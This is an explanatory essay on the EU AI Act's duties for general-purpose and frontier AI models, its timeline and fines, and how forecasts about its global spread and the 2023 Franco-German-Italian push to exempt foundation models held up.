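# How predictions about the EU AI Act's rules for frontier models held up

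## What the Act requires of the most capable AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Most of it covers products and services that use AI, such as a program that ranks job applicants or a camera system that recognises faces for the police. Articles 51 to 56 cover the large models on which companies build such products. They place their heaviest duties on the makers of the most capable models, which people in the field call frontier models.

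Most of these makers have their headquarters outside Europe, but the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces this rule from Article 2. The Act calls anyone it covers in this way a "provider", even if they give the model away.

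Scholars, lobbyists, campaigners and forecasters have been making predictions about these rules since before the rules existed. Some expected industry to strip them of most of their substance, others expected the rest of the world to copy them, and many doubted that anyone would ever enforce them. Whether a prediction came true often depends on details such as which firms owe which duties and when regulators can start imposing fines.

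### Why the first draft had no rules for models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many different products. In the debates of 2023, most people called these "foundation models". *Article 55*, a page of the unofficial online edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu, quotes the definition in full, including its exception for models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Once a firm adds an interface so that customers can use the model, it has an "AI system", the Act's other basic category, which has its own rules. A chatbot therefore comes under different rules from the model behind it. AI agents, programs that take actions as well as producing text, have no category of their own. The European Commission, in its published answers to common questions, treats an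 agent as a system that will typically contain a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules apply.

The Commission, the EU's executive, published its first draft of the Act in April 2021. The draft had no chapter on models and sorted AI by use. It proposed banning a few uses, including certain kinds of social scoring. Systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing counted as high-risk and had to meet a long list of requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes needed a label. All other systems had no new duties, and the Commission estimated at the time that this group would include 85% of AI systems.

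The scheme works only if each system has an "intended purpose", the Act's term for the use that the provider has in mind and describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Unlike a hiring tool, a language model that can draft a contract, tutor a pupil and write software has no intended purpose of that kind, so the scheme had no place for it. The draft would have covered the model only after a company had built it into a product such as a hiring tool. The duties would then have fallen on that company, which had not trained the model and might know little about how its maker had tested it.

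This gap was smaller in 2021 than it later appeared, because few consumer products ran on such models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the member states agreed on their joint position on the Act, and the chapter on general-purpose models took its present shape over the following year of negotiations.

### What every provider owes

The chapter has two tiers of duties. The lower tier requires documentation and disclosure from every provider of a general-purpose model. *Article 53*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, lists the four duties as they stand after the July 2026 amendments.

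First, the provider must write technical documentation and keep it current, covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for it. Second, the provider must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. This partly closes the gap in the 2021 draft. Third, the provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Authors and publishers may forbid data mining of their works, and the policy must include a way to find and obey those reservations. Fourth, the provider must publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

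Only the training summary has to be public. None of the four duties limits a model's capabilities, so a provider of a dangerous model could meet them all by describing it accurately.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information are exempt from the first two duties, but they still need the copyright policy and training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's chart of the two tiers, shows that providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

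### The upper tier: models with systemic risk

The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be large enough to affect the EU market or public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and able to spread through the many products that firms build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

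Under *Article 51*, a model can enter this tier in two ways. Benchmarks and other technical tools may show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the European Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The Commission has to revise this number when technical progress makes it out of date, and critics were asking for a revision before the duties applied.

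Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for this tier, or of learning that it will. A firm that has planned a big enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. If it doesn't, the Commission can designate the model anyway. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, another law firm's guide, adds that a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria, and that the Commission is to publish a list of the models in this tier.

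Article 55 then adds four duties to those of the lower tier:

- The provider must evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document the results. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
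- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
- It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These duties require action well beyond documentation, but they are loosely worded. The article does not list required tests, set a maximum level of risk or define "adequate". Even the term "serious incident" is hard to apply to models, because the Act defines it as a failure of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. The definition does not make clear whether an unreleased frontier model's misbehavior in an internal test would count.

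*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) criticizes how the Act defines systemic risk. It compares the Act with financial law, where systemic risk means failures that cascade between institutions. Hacker and colleagues question why discrimination or large-scale falsehoods should count as systemic only when they come from the most advanced models, since a cheap model used in thousands of products can do the same damage. This criticism of the definition seems right. The Commission can partly address it in practice, because it accepts that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach or the software around them, and it can designate such models. Hacker and colleagues reply that even the criteria for designation rely on the idea of "the most advanced" models.

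Because Article 55 is vague, Article 56 provides for a code of practice, a voluntary document that spells out what a provider can do to comply. The AI Office published it in July 2025. Signing does not in itself amount to compliance, but a signatory may point to the code as its way of meeting the duties. A firm that does not sign is not in breach, but it has to show other adequate means of complying. The European Commission (2025) told providers that non-signatories might face more requests for information and for access to their models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and its recitals describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". Only a formal European technical standard, once one exists, will give a provider the legal presumption that it complies.

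### Who makes the law and who supervises it

Three institutions make EU laws of this kind. The Commission drafts the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, each amend it, and it becomes law only when both have adopted the same text. Negotiators from all three usually work out that text behind closed doors, in meetings called trilogues. The working paper for the 2026 amendments, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is a 228-page table that sets the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement side by side.

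A trilogue deal still needs formal approval from the Parliament and the Council before it can become law. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text of the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, replacing amendments it had passed in March, but the Council had yet to adopt it. The AI Act itself took longer. According to European Sources Online, a documentation service, negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, the Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May. The Act was published on 12 July 2024, seven months after the informal agreement.

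The Commission can change some parts of the Act, including the 10^25 threshold, without a new law. It does this by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Moving the date on which a duty starts requires a new law and so, in practice, another trilogue. A forecast that the threshold would rise therefore depended on a different procedure from a forecast that the rules would be delayed.

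Supervision is also split. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office, which is not an independent agency. National authorities supervise most other AI, including most high-risk systems. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems that a firm builds on its own model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If a German company builds a hiring tool on an American firm's model, the AI Office supervises the model and the German authorities supervise the tool.

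The fines differ too. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an online reference edition, lists a maximum of 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for firms that engage in banned practices. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any provider with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in sales could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market, which might cost a provider more than the fine.

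### The dates

The whole Act entered into force at once, but its rules take effect in stages. The table lists the stages that matter for general-purpose models, with the high-risk rules for comparison.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force; almost no duties apply yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices begin |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models, in both tiers |
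| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for sensitive uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

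The last two rows show what the Omnibus postponed. Its recitals justify the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and apply that reasoning only to high-risk systems. The enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, as Stan (2026) reported for the news site The Next Web in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. People who heard in 2026 that "the AI Act" had been delayed could easily have missed that these powers were not.

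A model that reached the EU market in July 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while one that arrived a month later had to comply immediately.

### Four ways for a prediction to come true

"The EU will regulate frontier models" can mean at least four things, and it is useful to test them separately because often some have been true while others were false.

A rule is *adopted* when it is in the published law, which is usually clear from the text. It is *applied* when providers change what they do because of it, for instance by notifying the AI Office of a model or publishing a training summary. Evidence of this is patchier, since much of it comes from the companies and the Commission, which both have reasons to describe compliance favorably. A company may also have already been doing what the law requires. A rule is *enforced* when the AI Office uses its formal powers against a particular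 provider, starting with a request for information. It is *copied* when governments outside the EU put similar rules into their own law or companies follow the European rule in all their markets.

Suppose someone had predicted in July 2025 that the most capable models would be under binding EU rules by the end of that summer. The Act had already been adopted, and the prediction was fairly accurate about its application. The European Commission wrote in 2026, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, that it had been receiving information from providers and that most of the relevant ones had signed the code and were implementing it. The prediction was wrong about enforcement, because until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could hold what it called technical compliance dialogues with a provider but could not fine one that declined to take part.

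## 2020 to 2022: forecasts that Europe's AI rules would spread worldwide

European politicians envisioned a worldwide role for EU rules on AI before the Commission had drafted any. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, and Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, called for an AI equivalent of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR took effect in 2018 and soon changed what companies and governments did outside the EU. Charlotte Siegmann, an economics researcher at Oxford, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI collected some of the evidence in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the GDPR's rights to erase their data and to take it elsewhere, and they count six countries with similar new laws, including Japan and Argentina.

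The Commission's own statements were hopeful, but it attached no date or measure to them, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. In December 2018 it wrote that taking the lead on ethics could become a competitive advantage for European businesses worldwide. In February 2020 it observed that many countries had aligned their laws with EU data protection, and said the EU should "actively promote" its model of the internet in the same way. In its April 2021 draft of the Act, it predicted that greater trust would help the EU's own AI market flourish.

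In June 2022, Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, set out the economic reasoning of EU policymakers more fully in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. The EU would regulate first, and its companies would adapt first. Other countries would then adopt the European approach, and European companies would compete abroad under rules they already knew. This reasoning fails if other countries don't follow, or if they follow without any benefit to European firms.

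### The theory behind the forecasts

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded on it in a 2020 book. In her account, the EU can set rules for the world without persuading or threatening anyone. A company must follow EU rules when it serves European customers, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, which is known as the de facto effect. Engler gives the example of websites that ask visitors everywhere for consent to cookies. The de jure effect occurs when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because a company that already follows EU rules worldwide has reason to lobby against conflicting rules at home, or to want its local competitors to bear the same costs.

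Four of the five conditions in Bradford's theory look fairly favourable for a company that trains one model and sells it everywhere, at least once there are rules for models. The fifth depends on what the rules require.

For the EU's rules to spread, its market must be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and the Commission estimated 22%. Once a company has trained its model, serving European customers costs little, so the company has good reason to stay. But large sales elsewhere make the rules less likely to spread, because they make it worthwhile to build a separate product for the rest of the world.

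The EU must also have regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The GDPR's record was mixed. National authorities had issued 990 fines and penalties by the end of 2021, including a €746 million fine against Amazon. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. The Commission expected its draft AI Act to require between 1 and 25 extra staff in each member state. The final Act made the AI Office responsible for general-purpose models, so forecasters in 2022 were judging different supervisors from the ones those models eventually had.

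To spread, EU rules have to be stricter than other countries' rules on at least some points, or companies have nothing to change. Siegmann and Anderljung expected American rules to stay looser but thought China might go further than the EU in regulating private companies. The 2021 draft did not meet this condition for general-purpose models because it placed no duties on their makers.

The rules must apply to targets that cannot escape them by moving, a condition Bradford calls inelasticity. A provider can put its headquarters and data centres anywhere, but the Act still applies to what it sells in the EU, and consumers will not leave Europe to get a different chatbot. Delaying an EU release is an easier way to avoid the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought some developers might release products in other markets first and come to the EU later, or not at all.

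Finally, the product must be hard to split by region. Siegmann and Anderljung use "forking" to describe the point at which the European and non-European versions diverge. The fork comes early if a rule affects the training data, since the company then has to train two models, but late if the company only has to add an on-screen label, which it can show only to visitors with European internet addresses. Tesla once used a software update to reduce the functions of its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe, leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

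Bradford's theory predicts that EU rules will spread when five conditions hold, so a rule that stays in Europe does not refute it. Bradford would be wrong about AI if all five held and companies still routinely kept separate versions of their products, or if they adopted one version for reasons unrelated to the EU.

### One worldwide version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung turn the last condition into a comparison of costs. The company has already paid to develop a version that complies with EU law, so that cost is the same whatever it does elsewhere. What remains is the following, leaving aside the cost of meeting other countries' laws, which they expected to be lower:

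- L is the profit the company loses outside the EU if customers there like the EU version less.
- V is the cost of running the EU's safeguards for those customers, for instance by hiring more people to oversee the system.
- D is the cost of making and maintaining a second version.

The company sells one version worldwide if L + V is smaller than D.

Suppose a company's model cost $4.6 million to train, an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. The company's other figures are invented. It makes $50 million a year in profit outside the EU and $9 million inside it. A study for the Commission put the cost of complying with the high-risk rules at up to 17% of development costs, or about $0.8 million for this model, so the company stays in the EU. Selling the EU version everywhere would cost it $0.5 million in extra staff and 2% of its profit outside the EU, or $1 million, so L + V is $1.5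 million.

If the EU rule concerns training data, a second version requires another training run and costs at least $4.6 million, so the company sells one version everywhere and the rule spreads. If the company can instead meet the rule with a filter added after training, and maintaining a version without the filter costs $0.1 million, it saves $1.4 million by selling two versions. The rule then stays in Europe, even though customers dislike the EU version no more than in the first case.

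Growth can also reverse the result. If the company's profit outside the EU rises to $500 million, the same 2% loss is $10 million, more than twice the cost of a second training run. Whether the rule spreads depends on the cost of a second version relative to the profit at stake, so a more expensive model doesn't by itself make that more likely.

A provider can hardly carry out some of the final Act's duties only for Europeans. It writes technical documentation about a model, tests that model and protects its parameters from theft. It can do all of this without changing the model, so people outside Europe might get some benefit from the testing and security while using the same product they would have had anyway.

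### What companies would do

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, working mostly from the Commission's 2021 draft. Their tentative overall conclusion was that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely "for parts of the EU regulatory regime". Almost any outcome would be consistent with that, so their judgments on each part of the draft are more useful. They gave grades of likelihood instead of percentages.

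| Part of the 2021 draft | Would companies follow it outside the EU? |
|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely, as long as the requirements are new |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausibly, if customers see compliance as a sign of quality and the industry is not too regional |
| General-purpose systems and foundation models | Likely for some, under the conditions described below |
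| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some, if customers value disclosure |
| Policing, education, credit scoring and other regional or government uses | Likely not |
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition | Likely not |

The entry for general-purpose systems comes closest to a forecast about today's frontier models. It depended on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the final Act covered general-purpose systems, and whether compliance required changes as early as training. The Act's coverage of these systems had not been settled. In November 2021 the member states' negotiators proposed leaving them out of the high-risk category unless their makers intended them for high-risk uses. A May 2022 proposal would have made large providers meet some of the high-risk requirements if others might use their systems in high-risk areas.

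Siegmann and Anderljung thought providers might comply even without a legal duty. A business that wanted to use a language model to assess job applicants might require compliance in the contract, or the provider might want a reputation for complying. The provider could instead ban such uses, as OpenAI already did for GPT-3 with decisions about credit, jobs and housing.

This forecast succeeds if a provider changes how it trains, tests or documents a model because of the Act and then sells the same model elsewhere, and fails if providers confine their changes to Europe. Worldwide compliance alone doesn't confirm the forecast, because models may meet the requirements for reasons unrelated to the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that some models from companies such as Google and OpenAI might already meet many of the draft's high-risk requirements.

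Engler had been more sceptical overall two months earlier. He expected a clear effect on AI in products such as medical devices and industrial robots, because manufacturers save money by running one production line. But he also expected foreign companies and governments to help write the technical standards, so the EU would not set those rules alone. For AI in areas such as hiring and education, he distinguished international platforms from local software. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would affect everyone. A developer that builds a separate hiring model for each client would probably follow the Act only for its European clients and skip expensive steps such as human oversight elsewhere.

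Engler's analysis did not cover general-purpose models, so the later chapter on them can't directly confirm or refute his forecast. But by his reasoning, a single model that serves customers everywhere resembles LinkedIn more than the custom hiring tools. His forecast is right if companies apply the Act abroad mainly in regulated products and on international platforms. It is wrong if developers of local software also adopt the high-risk rules worldwide, or if even the platforms keep European and foreign users apart. Engler called predicting corporate behaviour "rife with potential for miscalculation".

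The two forecasts conflict most directly over chatbot labels. Engler expected websites around the world to tell visitors that they were talking to an AI, because the notice was trivial to add and nobody would build a separate chatbot for Europeans. But for apps that companies already adapt to each country, he thought the notice might stay in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung agreed that the notice would cost little, but pointed out that showing it only in Europe would cost just as little. They seem right that the low cost alone doesn't determine where companies will show the notice. In the terms of the cost example, V and D are both close to zero, so the choice depends on L, that is, on whether customers outside Europe like the notice, dislike it or don't care.

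### What governments would copy

Siegmann and Anderljung saw four ways the EU's rules could spread into foreign laws. A government might use them as a blueprint, the EU might promote them through international bodies, companies that already followed them might lobby for them at home, or the EU might make them a condition of trade. They thought the blueprint route was the most influential. Its biggest result might be that the requirements for high-risk systems became the "gold standard" for responsible AI, even in countries that chose a different list of risky uses.

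They expected this mostly in countries that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. They thought China was more likely to copy the rules than the US federal government, but did not expect it to restrict its own government's use of AI. Within the United States, they considered adoption by California and other states more plausible than federal adoption. Meltzer and Tielemans (2022), in *The European Union AI Act*, another Brookings publication, also predicted a "likely demonstration effect" on policymakers elsewhere, but did not name countries.

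The comparison with the GDPR is weaker on this point than officials implied. Governments had a commercial reason to copy the GDPR, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protections it judges adequate. The draft AI Act offered no comparable reward. Siegmann and Anderljung called this route to foreign adoption "currently implausible" in their summary, but in their detailed discussion they said only that they were unsure.

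A similar foreign law is also weak evidence of EU influence, since two governments may reach the same solution independently. Siegmann and Anderljung counted a de jure effect only if the EU had helped to cause the law. They noted, for example, that California passed a law in 2018, well before the EU's draft, requiring some bots to identify themselves. The evidence from Brazil was mixed. The lead legislator on a bill in its lower house said that the EU's work was the main inspiration, but the bill left AI to existing regulators and took a much more sector-by-sector approach than the EU's. For their forecast to hold, at least a few governments must adopt recognisably European requirements, with some record that they took them from the EU.

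Engler expected the Act to have only a moderate effect on foreign law, apart from its influence on online platforms. He also used a narrower definition than Siegmann and Anderljung, counting the pull of the EU market but not the persuasive appeal of its rules. They counted any spread from the EU, including through negotiation. If a government copied the Act purely out of admiration, that would count as a success for their forecast but would not affect Engler's.

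### Copying the weaknesses

Legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu accepted that the Act would probably spread but doubted that this would be good for European values. They submitted *Brussels Side-Effect* to a journal in June 2023 and updated it after negotiators agreed on the Act, to take account of its new chapter on general-purpose models.

Their argument starts from the EU's lack of a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The EU therefore based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works reasonably well for a faulty machine but badly for an injury to dignity or democracy that nobody can measure, or for many small harms that add up. The Act also leaves much of the detail to companies and private standards bodies. If companies and governments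 abroad then take compliance as proof that a system respects people's rights, they may neglect whatever the Act leaves out.

Almada and Radu thought this was more likely to happen through company practice than through foreign laws, because most other governments are free to add rules on rights. They also pointed to the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, which was drafting a treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty could have filled some of the gaps, but in November 2022 the EU's member governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for consistency with the Act.

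For this forecast to come true, the Act must spread and must also leave people outside Europe with weaker protection than they would otherwise have had. The second condition is demanding and seems to me the weak point of the argument, because in a country with no AI law, even an incomplete set of rules could be an improvement. The worry is stronger where the Act replaces something better, which is why the treaty matters.

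Almada and Radu were the only forecasters in this group to assess the systemic-risk rules. They expected the overall effect to be limited, but thought the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models were good candidates for a global standard. In February 2024, the systemic-risk rules were stricter than those of other jurisdictions, and a company could not avoid them by declaring its own model harmless. Few companies can train models covered by these rules, and even those companies might find it too expensive to make separate European versions.

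### How the forecasters' views changed

Bradford had applied her theory to the Act by 2023. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, a 2025 article that lists her work alongside that of Engler and of Siegmann and Anderljung, said that it was too early to test the idea against events, but that the idea probably overestimated the Act's global impact.

Almada had become more doubtful by 2025, when he published *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* He still described ways in which key features of the Act might spread, but found that theory and evidence pointed to limited EU influence. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports little copying of the Act and cites Almada and Radu for one explanation, that the EU had moved ahead of international work on AI at the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. In 2022, Siegmann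 and Anderljung had counted the EU's early start as an advantage because others can copy the first law on a subject.

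## 2023: the attempt to take foundation models out of the Act

In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to keep nearly all rules for general-purpose models out of the Act. Over the next four weeks, several people who followed the negotiations closely thought that the three governments might succeed, or that the dispute might stop the whole law from passing.

### From the Parliament's text to the November walkout

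The European Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) compared the drafts in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* and found that this was the first formal EU position to deal with foundation models. The Parliament's version set the same rules for all foundation model providers, from Google to a new start-up. Each would have to register its model in a public EU database and describe its data sources, capabilities, limits, foreseeable risks, computing power and benchmark results. Companies behind systems like ChatGPT would also have to disclose that their content was produced by AI and guard against illegal output (Reuters, *Draft EU artificial intelligence rules could hurt Europe*, 2023). The maximum fine was 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million.

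On 30 June more than 160 executives protested in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The signatories included the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the three founders of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that trains its own language models. They predicted, without giving dates, that innovative companies could move their activities abroad, that investors could withdraw money from European models, and that a "critical productivity gap" with the United States would follow.

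The letter's signatories accepted the need for some rules, writing that safety testing before release, labels on AI-generated content and a duty of care in development "must be enforced". They objected to fixing the details in law while so little was known about the risks. They wanted the Act to state broad principles and an expert body at EU level to apply them, in dialogue with industry. The EU later adopted a fairly similar arrangement, with a loosely worded Article 55, an AI Office and a code of practice. Philipp Hacker, the legal scholar who later criticised the Act's definition of systemic risk, signed the letter. By December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, listed him among the academics who wanted binding requirements for these models.

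Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so it negotiated on behalf of the 27 governments. For the trilogue of 24 October, it proposed a compromise with three tiers. All foundation models would have to meet transparency requirements. Models classed as "very capable", based on their training compute, would have further duties, including tests by approved outside experts. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

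Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, and the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, responded the same day with a joint statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They accepted tiers in principle but rejected compute as the basis for them, because they saw no link between the size of a training run and the risk of the model. They proposed that every provider document its model and test it internally. Providers that kept their models closed would also need outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards, while those that published the model and its risk documentation would have no further obligations.

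The negotiators seemed to have reached a consensus by the end of October, according to *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023), a Euronews report. The apparent consensus broke down on 10 November, when the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on foundation models because Spain no longer had a clear mandate from the governments, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). France and Germany wanted Spain to withdraw the tiered approach.

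Kai Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss and worked on the Act, estimated its chances in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that when he left the room that Friday, he would have given it "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he was back to 50-50 on whether it would pass before the European elections of June 2024. His estimates were for the whole Act, not only its rules for models.

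France, Germany and Italy mattered so much because they needed only one more government to form a blocking minority in the Council. A text needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and these three have almost half of the population between them.

On 17 November Table.Media reported that the BDI and MEDEF, the main employers' and industry groups in Germany and France, had written to the negotiators to oppose a two-tier approach. The next day the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* recorded. A Reuters report, carried in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), presented the pact as likely to speed up the European negotiations, but an anonymous Parliament official called it "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's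 *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

### The case for regulating uses and not models

In a joint paper of about two pages, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, the governments of Italy, France and Germany (2023) said that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the risks lie in the applications. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models.

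Every developer would have to publish a model card, a standard description of the model. It would include details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limits, results of bias studies, and security tests. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report developers that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations where this was needed for transparency. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the problem, the EU could set up a system of sanctions after an impact assessment.

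Three arguments of uneven strength supported this. The first was consistency with the Commission's 2021 draft, which sorted AI by use. Under the joint paper, the Act would have covered ChatGPT, the product, but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared models to a programming language in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Mensch argued that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than regulate the language.

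The second is ignorance, since in 2023 there were few agreed tests for dangerous capabilities and no agreed definition of a very capable model. DigitalEurope (2023), a trade association, wrote in a joint industry letter of 23 November that the concept of a "high-impact" model could not be measured and would not last. A mistaken test written into the law would take years to amend, whereas a code can change within months. The three governments said they opposed "un-tested norms", and they meant to base the model cards on what developers already did.

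Competition was probably the governments' main concern, though it came last in the paper's argument. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, a column for Fortune, pointed out that SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha and that the German government championed the company. Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, led Mistral's lobbying. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, he warned that the Act could kill the company because European start-ups lacked the resources to comply. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because much of the cost of documenting and testing a model is the same however many customers the provider has, so it weighs more on a small company.

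Mensch's comparison doesn't hold up well, because someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how, while a capable enough model can supply the knowledge. *Protect the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also argued that it is odd to call a model only an ingredient in other products when OpenAI sells access to its models directly.

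Regulating only the uses of AI would also have kept the gap in the 2021 draft, which left the duties to companies that had not trained the model. Even the German AI Association (2023), which backed the joint paper, conceded much of this on 30 November. It wrote that companies building on a model without adequate documentation face costly workarounds and a liability risk they can't manage. It expected them to adopt less AI as a result, or to turn to the largest developers, which could afford to indemnify them. In that case the exemption would have hurt European model makers by driving their customers to American ones. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized companies, wanted requirements on foundation models for similar reasons.

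The argument that nobody knows which tests will work is better, but it supports less than the three governments asked for. It is a reason to let an expert body set the tests instead of writing them into the law, but hardly a reason to leave out the duty to test. The June letter had made roughly the same distinction.

Stanford CRFM assessed each of the Parliament's disclosure duties and judged that most would cost a provider very little, because developers already kept the information for their own purposes. A few, such as summarising the training data, would have "some cost". The assessment left out legal fees, which matter for a small company, and the centre said it could not estimate the cost of the duties for the most capable models.

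Tiers were meant to spare small companies, but governments trying to protect those companies opposed them because they expected that, without tiers, everyone would owe only a model card. Mistral also did not intend to stay small. By August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues listed Mistral Large among eight models that outside estimates put above the Act's 10^25 threshold. Mistral was right to expect that the upper tier would apply to it, and sooner than supporters of the tiers had suggested.

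### The warnings

People who wanted binding rules responded with letters. On 26 November the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others wrote to Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. Their letter, the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), said that companies writing their own codes "may prioritise their profits over public safety", and that separate codes for each company would create a patchwork of standards that was expensive to supervise. It also said that the EU could lose its lead in regulation to the United States and China because of the delay.

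Two more letters carried better-known names from AI research, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who also signed, quoted both at length in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, where he wrote that the Act was "on the ropes" and that in the worst case five years of work would produce nothing. The letter to the German government argued that only providers know a model's training data, safeguards and likely weaknesses, and that if they do not deal with severe risks at the model level, nobody will. The other letter responded to the competition argument by saying that training a high-impact model costs so much that the rules would bind fewer than 20 companies in the world, while thousands of European companies building on the models would benefit.

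That last claim was a forecast that can be roughly checked. The eight models that Bommasani and colleagues counted in August 2024 came from seven developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and ByteDance. The signatories were right about the scale, at least when the Act entered into force.

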